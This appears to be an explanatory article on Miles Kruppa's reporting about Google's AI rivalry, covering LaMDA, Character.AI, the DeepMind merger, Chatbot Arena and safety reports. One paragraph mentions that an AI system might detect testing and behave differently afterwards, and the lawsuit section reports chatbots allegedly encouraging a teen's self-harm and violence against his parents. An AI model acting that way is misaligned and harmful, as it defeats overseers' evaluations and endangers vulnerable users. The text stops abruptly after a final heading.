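# Miles Kruppa's reporting on the talent war and rivalry among AI labs

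## Miles Kruppa's work and the companies he covered

Miles Kruppa is a business journalist in San Francisco who covered Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for The Wall Street Journal from June 2022 to April 2025. In those years a handful of companies raced to build the most capable AI models, and they competed for researchers about as hard as for customers, in what the press called the AI talent war. Google had a large part in it because its staff had invented much of the technology and some of those inventors had since left. Kruppa's reports, several written with colleagues, covered the people who left, Google's effort to catch up with its rival OpenAI, and the $2.7 billion deal that brought one researcher back.

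Kruppa covered finance before AI. After earning an English degree at Rice University in 2016, Kruppa reported on hedge funds for the trade publication Absolute Return, then on venture capital and start-ups for the Financial Times, including the deals, people and institutions that fund Silicon Valley (Roush, 2025, *The Information hires Kruppa to cover AI*). Kruppa moved to the Journal five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a beat that had mostly been about search advertising and antitrust became one about AI.

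In April 2025 Kruppa joined The Information, a subscription news site about technology, and returned to covering finance. According to the site's profile, Kruppa covers big investors in AI, including credit and private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds. One article there explains the financing of a $30 billion data centre for Meta. Other articles listed there cover Gulf investors and, in a piece written with Anissa Gardizy, Google's attempt to compete with the chipmaker Nvidia.

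Kruppa left the Journal before the summer of 2025, so his reports there do not cover Meta's effort that summer to recruit researchers from its rivals with very large pay offers. They also predate June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, the researcher at the centre of the $2.7 billion deal, announced that he was moving from Google to OpenAI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Other reporters have since taken on the subject at the Journal, which hired Erin Woo from The Information in August 2026 to cover Google (Roush, *WSJ hires Woo to cover Google*, 2026).

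### The rival labs

Google had two AI labs when Kruppa took up the beat. Google Brain, where Shazeer worked, was the company's own research group in California. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, software that could match the full range of human mental abilities. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis reminded staff, in a message that Google DeepMind (2023) published, that many people thought this was science fiction when DeepMind started in 2010. The two labs competed with each other, in what The Next Web described as an internal rivalry. Alphabet merged them in April 2023 under the name Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

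OpenAI began partly as a response to Google, a history covered in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Journal report by Kruppa and Sam Schechner. Elon Musk and other technology entrepreneurs and investors founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, saying they wanted to keep AI from falling prey to corporate interests. Musk left the board in 2018. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made OpenAI the leading lab, "at least in the public imagination" (Fortune, 2026).

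Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would build the technology behind ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Bing had never been much of a threat to Google, but a chatbot that answered questions directly might draw people away from Google's search engine. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue, which came to nearly $283 billion in 2022. This is why so much of Kruppa's reporting from 2023 treats the research question of when a chatbot is fit to release as a business emergency.

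Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the third rival, in 2021. It makes the chatbot Claude and competes with Google, which is also an investor. A $300 million deal with Google in February 2023 gave Anthropic cash and access to cloud computing. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported that Google had committed $10 billion in cash, at a valuation of $350 billion, and might invest another $30 billion. Google therefore stands to gain from a competitor's success, so "race" only loosely describes what these firms are doing.

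### The transformer, and why so few people seemed able to use it

Shazeer is known largely for *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper he wrote with seven other researchers at Google. It introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT (the T stands for "transformer") and nearly every chatbot since.

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives each possible next word a probability. A chatbot runs such a model repeatedly, adding one word each time. Before 2017, the leading designs processed text in order and kept a running summary, which tended to lose information about early words. The method was also slow because the computer had to finish each word before starting the next, so it couldn't take full advantage of the chips suited to this work, which can do thousands of calculations at once.

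The transformer drops the running summary and lets each word draw directly on the others. In the unfinished sentence "The letters in the old cabinet", the next word should probably be "were" rather than "was", because the verb belongs to "letters", even though "cabinet" is closer. The model turns every word into three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the query of the latest word with the key of each word so far by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to blend the values. If training has gone well, "letters" gets a large weight and the prediction reflects its plural form. The paper writes the whole step as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Dividing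 by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that a single word gets all the weight.

All of this consists of multiplying tables of numbers, so during training the chips can work on every position in a text at the same time. That made it practical to train much bigger models on much more text.

Google published the transformer design for anyone to read. OpenAI used it, and ChatGPT, in the words of the Fox Business reprint, "piggybacked on early AI advances made at Google itself." The usual explanation for why companies still paid so much for particular people is that the paper describes the design but leaves out most of the practical knowledge needed to train large models. The largest model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Later models needed thousands of chips for weeks or months. In runs that large, machines fail partway through, training can become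 unstable for no obvious reason, and a poor choice of data may show up only after the money is spent. People learn to handle these problems by training large models, and only a few companies could afford to let them practise. Shazeer had experience with both the design and large-scale training. He had helped to invent the transformer, then joined a Google chatbot project as the team was feeding it more data and computing power.

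It is harder to say how scarce such people really were. Employers believed they were scarce and paid accordingly, but a high price also reflects fear of what a rival might do with the same person. The library abstract of *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024) mentions a debate about whether the technology giants were overspending on AI, which the price alone cannot settle.

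### The Journal reports

Four pieces from Kruppa's time at the Journal carry most of the story.

| Date | Headline | Byline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2023 | *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* | Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner, with a contribution by Sarah Krouse | Google's refusal to release a chatbot, and the departure of the two researchers behind it |
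| April 2023 | *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Search to Include Chat AI* | Miles Kruppa | An interview with the chief executive of Google and Alphabet |
| July 2023 | *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* | Miles Kruppa and Deepa Seetharaman | The Google co-founder's return to work on AI |
| 26 September 2024 | *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* | Miles Kruppa and Lauren Thomas | The deal with Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI |

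Kruppa's co-authors are easy to overlook. Pixel Envy's *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post that quotes the March 2023 report, names both Kruppa and Schechner, but only Kruppa discussed the report on the Journal's podcasts. The Journal's March 2024 report on million-dollar pay packages for AI specialists often appears alongside these four, but it was written by Katherine Bindley, not Kruppa.

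The podcasts come closest to Kruppa's own commentary on his reporting. Two days after the first report, he and the host Zoe Thomas discussed why Google had been cautious, and whether that had lost the company its lead, in The Wall Street Journal's *Did Google’s Caution Give Microsoft a Lead in AI?* (2023). In a longer conversation on 17 March, on The Journal's *Why Google Is Behind in the AI Race* (2023), an episode of the newspaper's daily podcast, Kruppa explained why Google had moved more slowly on chatbots and what it stood to lose now that Microsoft had reached the market first. He returned in April for The Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on How AI Could Change Search* (2023), and in July for The Wall Street Journal's *Google Co-Founder Returns to Help With AI Efforts* (2023), which covered how managers and staff felt Brin's presence.

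### How the reporting is sourced

Reporters learn what happens inside a company like Google mainly from people who are not supposed to talk. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he published conversations with one of its chatbots, and said the disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. An employee who describes a private meeting to a newspaper runs a similar risk, so the reporter agrees to withhold the name from readers and instead prints a phrase, most often "people familiar with the matter".

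The March 2023 report uses several different phrases for its unnamed sources. It cites "people who heard the remarks" for what Shazeer and a fellow researcher, Daniel De Freitas, told colleagues about the future of chatbots, so those sources had firsthand knowledge. It cites "people briefed on the matter" for a hurried demonstration to Pichai, and they may have heard about it from somebody else. "People familiar with the efforts" could be almost anyone, from a member of the team to an outside adviser. Each plural means at least two sources, but the claim about how executives wanted to treat website owners rests on one, "a person familiar with the matter".

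Much of the report is better sourced than that. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, spoke under his own name about Google's early refusals to release the chatbot. He worked on it until 2020, so he is a good witness for that period but a poor one for what followed. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, gave an interview. The report also quotes an email from Pichai to employees and draws on public material: a 2020 Google research paper, a company blog post, and a video interview in which Shazeer talks about leaving.

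A reader cannot tell how many unnamed people spoke, how senior they were, or what they wanted. Shazeer and De Freitas declined to be interviewed. The story makes both of them look far-sighted, but it is unclear whether the people describing their frustration were friends, former teammates or neither. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had kept it from wider release for "various reasons" over the years. His reply effectively confirms that Google held the chatbot back. The reason is less certain, because Nemade and the unnamed sources pointed to Google's standards for safety and fairness, while the spokesman was vaguer.

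The later reports are harder for a reader to check because they rely on unnamed sources. The extract in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* attributes the $2.7 billion figure to "people with knowledge of the deal", and the extract in *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google*, also on Slashdot, attributes the account of Brin's growing involvement in AI to "people familiar with the matter".

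In an on-the-record interview, the source is known but chooses what to disclose. Pichai told Kruppa in April 2023 that Google would bring chatbot technology into search, but Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, complained that such statements could "feel frustratingly incremental."

Readers can sometimes check reported deal figures with arithmetic. In its story on Google's first Anthropic deal, a $300 million investment, Fortune cited the Financial Times for a stake of roughly 10 percent and The New York Times for a possible valuation of roughly $5 billion. At that valuation, $300 million would buy 6 percent. Either one of the figures was imprecise or the two newspapers were describing different transactions.

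All four Journal pieces are news reports, not statements of Kruppa's own opinions about the risks of AI. The March 2023 headline, that Google gave Microsoft "an opening", sounds like criticism of Google's caution. But in the article, Kruppa and Schechner wrote that Google's approach "could prove to be prudent", and pointed to the limits Microsoft had just put on its own chatbot after users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers. Retellings tend to leave out this qualification. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* summarised the report as describing a "golden opportunity" that Google's overly cautious leaders had missed, a firmer judgement than Kruppa and Schechner had made.

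## The chatbot Google would not release, and the researchers who left

The opportunity that Google supposedly missed began as a side project. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer at Google's YouTube, set out to build a chatbot that could imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier one. The chatbot, first named Meena, could eventually debate philosophy, chat about its favourite television shows and make up puns about cows and horses, according to Kruppa and Schechner's March 2023 report.

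Google kept the project quiet for years. Some employees were nervous about it because of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Adolf Hitler. Google first disclosed Meena in a 2020 research paper, where it said it had trained the program on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation.

OpenAI had already given researchers a version of a similar model, GPT-2, but at first withheld it from the public, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Meena's developers wanted at least a similarly limited release. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager, told Kruppa and Schechner that they did so because of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

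Noam Shazeer then joined from Google Brain, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). From 2020 he and De Freitas also tried to get it into Google Assistant, the voice-controlled helper that more than 500 million people used every month for tasks like checking the weather. This request got further than the others, and the Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives stopped short of a public demo. The public saw only two prerecorded conversations, which Sundar Pichai presented on stage in May 2021, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

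By then the two researchers were losing patience. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November. Shazeer said in a video interview that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." Their product came out the next year and let people talk to chatbots playing roles such as Socrates or a psychologist.

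Google may again have come close to releasing LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired in 2022, said the company considered a release at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea after his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused an internal row. Lemoine is the report's only source for this, and he was in a dispute with Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built partly on LaMDA.

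De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to release a product, but Google didn't. They left a year before ChatGPT came out, so the rivalry that followed its release cannot explain their departure.

### What "safety" meant at Google

The principles behind the refusals date from 2018. Google's staff had protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to identify potential drone targets, and Pichai responded with seven rules for the company's AI work. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* (2023) lists them. Two apply directly to a chatbot: Google's AI should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and Google should build and test it for safety.

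In practice, the worry was that the chatbot might write something offensive, as Tay had, or something false. Language models tend to make up an answer when they lack the information to give a true one, which researchers call hallucination. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told Kruppa and Schechner that LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Elizabeth Reid, the search executive, compared such models to a child who feels obliged to answer and makes up something plausible.

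Bias was the third concern, and it had already caused a public fight. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with others on the dangers of large language models. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) lists biased output and misinformation among the pitfalls the company's ethicists foresaw. Gebru said Google fired her in late 2020 for refusing to retract the paper and complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough.

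Many researchers use "AI safety" for a different problem, losing control of a very capable system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and resists correction. A chatbot that invents a restaurant is unreliable but still under its makers' control. A company can estimate how often a chatbot gives false or abusive answers by asking it thousands of questions, but a system that could tell when it was being tested might pass such a test and behave differently afterwards. Kruppa and Schechner mention artificial general intelligence as part of the history, but none of the refusals they describe was based on a fear of losing control. The episode is evidence about whether a company keeps to its own release standards under pressure, but not about how Google would handle a dangerous system.

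### Was the caution a mistake?

Google lost the race to release a chatbot first, and it also lost the two researchers. But Microsoft's trouble with Bing is one of several points in the article in favour of caution. The February previews of both companies' chatbots contained factual errors, and Pichai reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market.

Releasing a chatbot quickly also carried risks. After Bard made a mistake in a promotional video, Google's market value fell by $100 billion in a day, according to Tech Brew. Pixel Envy guessed that Google's managers felt "somewhat vindicated" by Microsoft's troubles, and argued that Google could win users quickly whenever it chose, because it ran the world's most popular website. If so, arriving late would hurt Google much less than it would hurt a start-up.

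Nobody can know what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA in 2021. It might have succeeded like ChatGPT, or Google might have had to withdraw it, as Microsoft did with Tay. People who complain that Google threw away a lead assume LaMDA would have succeeded.

### The monopoly explanation

The US Justice Department gave a less flattering reason for the delay. In the autumn of 2023 it was in court accusing Google of illegally dominating online search, mainly by paying billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in web browsers. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported that the department also argued Google had been far ahead in chatbots and had held the technology back for fear of losing its monopoly. As evidence, government lawyers pointed to how quickly Google released AI tools once Microsoft entered the race.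 They needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and one way was to show that it had deliberately delayed a useful technology. A similar argument had worked in the case that broke up AT&T in the 1980s.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had held back because it feared the chatbot would give false or abusive answers, and had thought a public release would be irresponsible at that stage. His account matches what Nemade had told the Journal, but it also suited Google's case in an antitrust trial. Alba and Nylen noted that Google's executives talked up their mastery of AI almost everywhere else.

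The speed of Google's response shows that it could have released something sooner, but it is weak evidence of motive. A company that sincerely thought its chatbot unready might still lower its standards once a competitor threatened its main business.

Google's refusal to let a few outside researchers try Meena is better explained by fear of embarrassment than by a wish to protect its monopoly, since giving them access would hardly have affected advertising revenue. The department's theory is more persuasive for a public release, because a chatbot that answered questions directly was a real threat to search.

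The two motives also overlap. Current and former employees told Kruppa and Schechner that executives feared public demos could harm both Google's reputation and its search advertising. People use the search engine because they trust it, so a chatbot that misinformed them would have hurt both users and the business. Website owners were another commercial worry, because a program that condenses many sites into one paragraph gives readers less reason to visit any of them. Google was already in long-running feuds with publishers over traffic.

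### The launch of Bard

If competition weakened Google's safety practice, the change should show in how the company handled Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023, shortly after the Journal's report. Bloomberg investigated the launch a month later, in an article that Insurance Journal ran in full as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Its reporters drew on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

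Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would end in a crash. A third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

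Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. In December 2022, after senior leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still required a score of 100 percent, but she said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Gennai, a senior official, was linking a lower standard to the need for speed, though Bloomberg did not report what Bard scored.

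In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. She disputed that the decision was hers alone, saying she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority, but neither he nor Gennai denied in their statements that reviewers had advised against the launch.

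Some people Bloomberg spoke to disagreed with the critics. They thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nemade, who had described the early refusals to the Journal, told Bloomberg he saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red.

More than a dozen workers dated the turning point to the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, almost two years before ChatGPT, so competition does not explain everything that was wrong. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as children and biometrics. If that was also true when Meena's team asked for a release, executives had a lot of discretion in applying the safety and fairness standards, and could hold back one product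 but release a similar one once they came under pressure.

### The lawsuits over Character.AI

Outside Google, De Freitas and Shazeer could release what they liked, and Character.AI became popular with teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, both founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. According to a summary by the Tech Justice Law Project, her lawyers argued that the defendants had recklessly designed a psychologically exploitative product and marketed it to children. Other families also sued. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one case a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits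 on screen time.

The alleged harm was that a lonely user became attached to the program and came to treat it as a person, not that it gave false or biased answers. Some of Google's researchers had warned about something close to this, and their warnings became important in court.

Google argued that it had only invested in the company and sold it services, and had neither made nor distributed the app. All the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. The founders also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

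The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) let most of the case proceed. One of Garcia's two theories about Google was that it had supplied a defective component. The judge wrote that using technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, would not be enough to support this claim. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to Character.AI and that the app could not have run without Google Cloud's computing power. Those allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

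The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it. Garcia cited internal research into the dangers of Google's models, including the risk that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to their text. The judge held that the allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The warnings that had helped to justify keeping LaMDA in-house now counted against Google. Unfortunately, this might lead company lawyers to advise against such research.

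The judge's order also recounts Google's refusal to release LaMDA on grounds of safety and fairness. This does not independently confirm the Journal's report, because a court at that stage has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. Garcia also alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting its brand, which goes well beyond anything Kruppa and Schechner found. Pichai's attempt to keep the founders at Google fits poorly with that allegation.

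The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech, and gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. The judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and that the two companies were "entirely separate". Character.AI told Futurism that it looked forward to defending the case on its merits.

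In January 2026 Character.AI, both its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, dates the final dismissal to October 2026. No court decided whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared responsibility for it.

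By then Character.AI was failing. It had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company attributed its collapse to high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt. The lawsuits were therefore only part of the trouble at a company losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

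The remaining legal fight is largely about data. The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, and that Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the technology. Attorneys general from 42 states objected, arguing that the buyer should have to honour the original privacy promises and that the court should protect sensitive chats, especially those of minors. According to Jones, the states also want the sale to exclude models trained on such data, since deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. A bankruptcy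 judge in Delaware is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

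## Google's merged lab and Sergey Brin's return

On 20 April 2023, a month after Google opened Bard to the public, Sundar Pichai announced that the company would merge its AI labs Google Brain and DeepMind into a single unit, Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) covered the announcement in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. Pichai's reason for the merger was that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The new unit's main project was Gemini, a general-purpose model meant to rival OpenAI's GPT-4.

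Demis Hassabis gained the most from the merger, because he now ran the lab that Google was counting on to catch OpenAI. People inside Google had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. It was famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In return DeepMind gave up much of its independence, which its founders had once wanted to extend. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help separate it from Google, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing for the split, according to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

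Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI and research work, appeared to lose authority. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean would leave management to become chief scientist, reporting to Pichai but not overseeing large teams. James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on responsible AI, so some of the company's expertise on harmful output stayed outside the lab building its most important model.

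### Brin in the office

In July 2023 Kruppa and Deepa Seetharaman reported that Sergey Brin was back at work at Google, which he had founded with Larry Page in 1998. He had stepped down from an executive role at Alphabet in 2019. Now he was coming to the Mountain View headquarters three or four days a week and sitting with the researchers building Gemini. Kruppa and Seetharaman wrote that he also held weekly discussions of new AI research and intervened in the hiring of sought-after researchers.

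Brin and the team discussed "loss curves", which the article explained as a way of measuring a program's performance over time. A Slashdot reader objected that this could sound like a comparison of finished products. A loss curve shows how badly a model predicts its training text as training goes on. It should fall quickly and then more slowly. If it jumps or flattens too early, the team has to decide whether to stop an expensive run. Brin was therefore following the work closely, although current and former employees said he had needed to catch up on recent developments and hadn't contributed much code.

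Google said Brin had no new formal role beyond co-founder and board member. That understates his influence, because he and Page still controlled most of Alphabet's votes. A person familiar with Pichai's thinking said the chief executive was excited to have Brin there, and some researchers took Brin's presence as an endorsement of their work. Employees might well hesitate to complain about a controlling shareholder working alongside them, so the article's mostly warm picture may omit some resentment.

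The same power helps a founder recruit. An ordinary manager needs other people's approval to match a start-up's offer, but Brin could probably get an exception made. A candidate who doubted that Google would ever release anything might also believe a promise from him more readily than one from a vice president. Google needed the help because several researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left and raised hundreds of millions of dollars for competing companies. But Kruppa and Seetharaman named nobody whom Brin had hired or persuaded to stay. The best-known case came a year later, when he helped to bring back Noam Shazeer, who left again in 2026.

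### Money for a rival

Google was also financing a competitor. On 27 October 2023 Kruppa and his colleague Berber Jin reported that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic, with $500 million upfront and the rest over time. Their report cited people familiar with the matter, according to TheFly, a financial news service. An Anthropic spokesperson soon confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Bets $2 Billion, Inks Cloud Deal With Startup Anthropic* (2023).

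The investment was a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares when the company next raises money. This let Anthropic take the cash before settling on a valuation. It had discussed $20 billion to $30 billion, which some thought too high, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

The Journal also reported that Anthropic had already signed a contract with Google's cloud-computing business worth more than $3 billion over several years, a detail repeated by Music Business Worldwide. That was more than Google was promising to invest in Anthropic. Amazon, which runs a larger cloud business, had committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic a month earlier, so Google had reason to worry about losing a big customer as well as missing a good investment. However, Anthropic could use some of Google's investment to hire the researchers Google was trying to keep.

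### Chatbot Arena

Labs competing for customers and staff want proof that they are ahead. By late 2024, many looked for it on the website Chatbot Arena. Two doctoral students at Berkeley, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, ran the site without pay. Kruppa profiled them in the Journal that December, and Low (2024) reposted the article as *A New Service Ranks AI Systems By Forcing Their Bots To Compete*.

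Chatbot Arena became popular because ordinary tests were getting less reliable. Their questions had ended up in the text that models trained on, so a model might score well only because it had seen the answers. On the site, a visitor asks any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By December 2024 it had collected two million votes on more than 170 models.

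The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams, because simply counting wins would make a model that mostly met weak opponents look strong. The method gives each model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. A model with score A beats a model with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 100 points means about 64 percent. The site looks for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Two models that have never met can be compared through opponents they have in common.

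Joseph Spisak, a product manager at Meta, told Kruppa, "Everyone is striving to be at the top of this leaderboard." In November 2024 an experimental version of Gemini tied with OpenAI for first place. OpenAI pulled ahead a few days later, and Google soon caught up with another release. Oriol Vinyals, who helped run Gemini, celebrated online with three popcorn emojis. Kruppa reported that the main objection to the site was that voters may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, which led some researchers to call it "vibes-based."

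In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, and Google tested 10. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so picking the highest of ten favors a lucky one. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

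They also looked at the exchange of first place that Kruppa had described. Google had topped the table on 14 November and again on 21 November, which they thought unlikely unless it was testing several versions at once. If they are right, some of that week's apparently rapid progress came from Google and OpenAI choosing among models they already had.

The other complaint was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

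The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so in their view it is a poor guide to how people vote. They put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. They also pointed out that some of the researchers' larger estimates came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

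LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of its authors also worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. LMArena answered the experiment with identical copies by saying that the gap was within the normal margin of error, but that does not help its case much. A company that can choose between two scores within the margin of error will publish the higher one and announce its first place before new votes have corrected the score.

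LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company could test multiple versions, and to mark some new scores as provisional. Angelopoulos and Chiang had told Kruppa that they weren't considering a for-profit venture. In 2025 they turned the project into a company, according to Contrary Research.

### Gemini's recovery and a late safety report

The evidence for Google's recovery goes beyond one leaderboard. Gemini came out in December 2023, the year Hassabis had told staff it would. Two years later Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, Nolan (2026) wrote in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched". The recovery is the best evidence that the merger worked, though Google's money and its own chips would also have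 helped two separate labs.

The recovery also brought a new dispute about safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. According to TIME, Google published a card with only a short section on safety 22 days later, and a 17-page document with details of specific tests on 28 April. In that document, Google concluded that the model was significantly better in areas including hacking, but not yet dangerous. These tests covered a different kind of risk from the false and offensive answers that had worried Google's reviewers in 2023.

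In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises it had made in 2024. They wrote in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that Google had promised to be open about its testing, including any part governments played in it. They asked for a timetable for future safety reports and the names of outside testers.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The institute therefore could not have found a problem in time to delay the launch.

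Google also had a defence from April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that the model was an "experimental" release, that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would come with the full launch. Senior leaders had also called Bard "experimental" when they approved it over their reviewers' objections. The label was hard to reconcile with Google's decision, days before Doshi spoke, to offer the model to all free users. The lawmakers rightly argued that a model anyone can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it.

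Other labs also disclosed little about safety. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta had published a similarly thin card for Llama 4 and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Competition is a plausible reason for Google's delay, since the company said it wanted the model in people's hands "asap", but the late paperwork does not show that Google skipped any tests.

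### Hassabis steps aside

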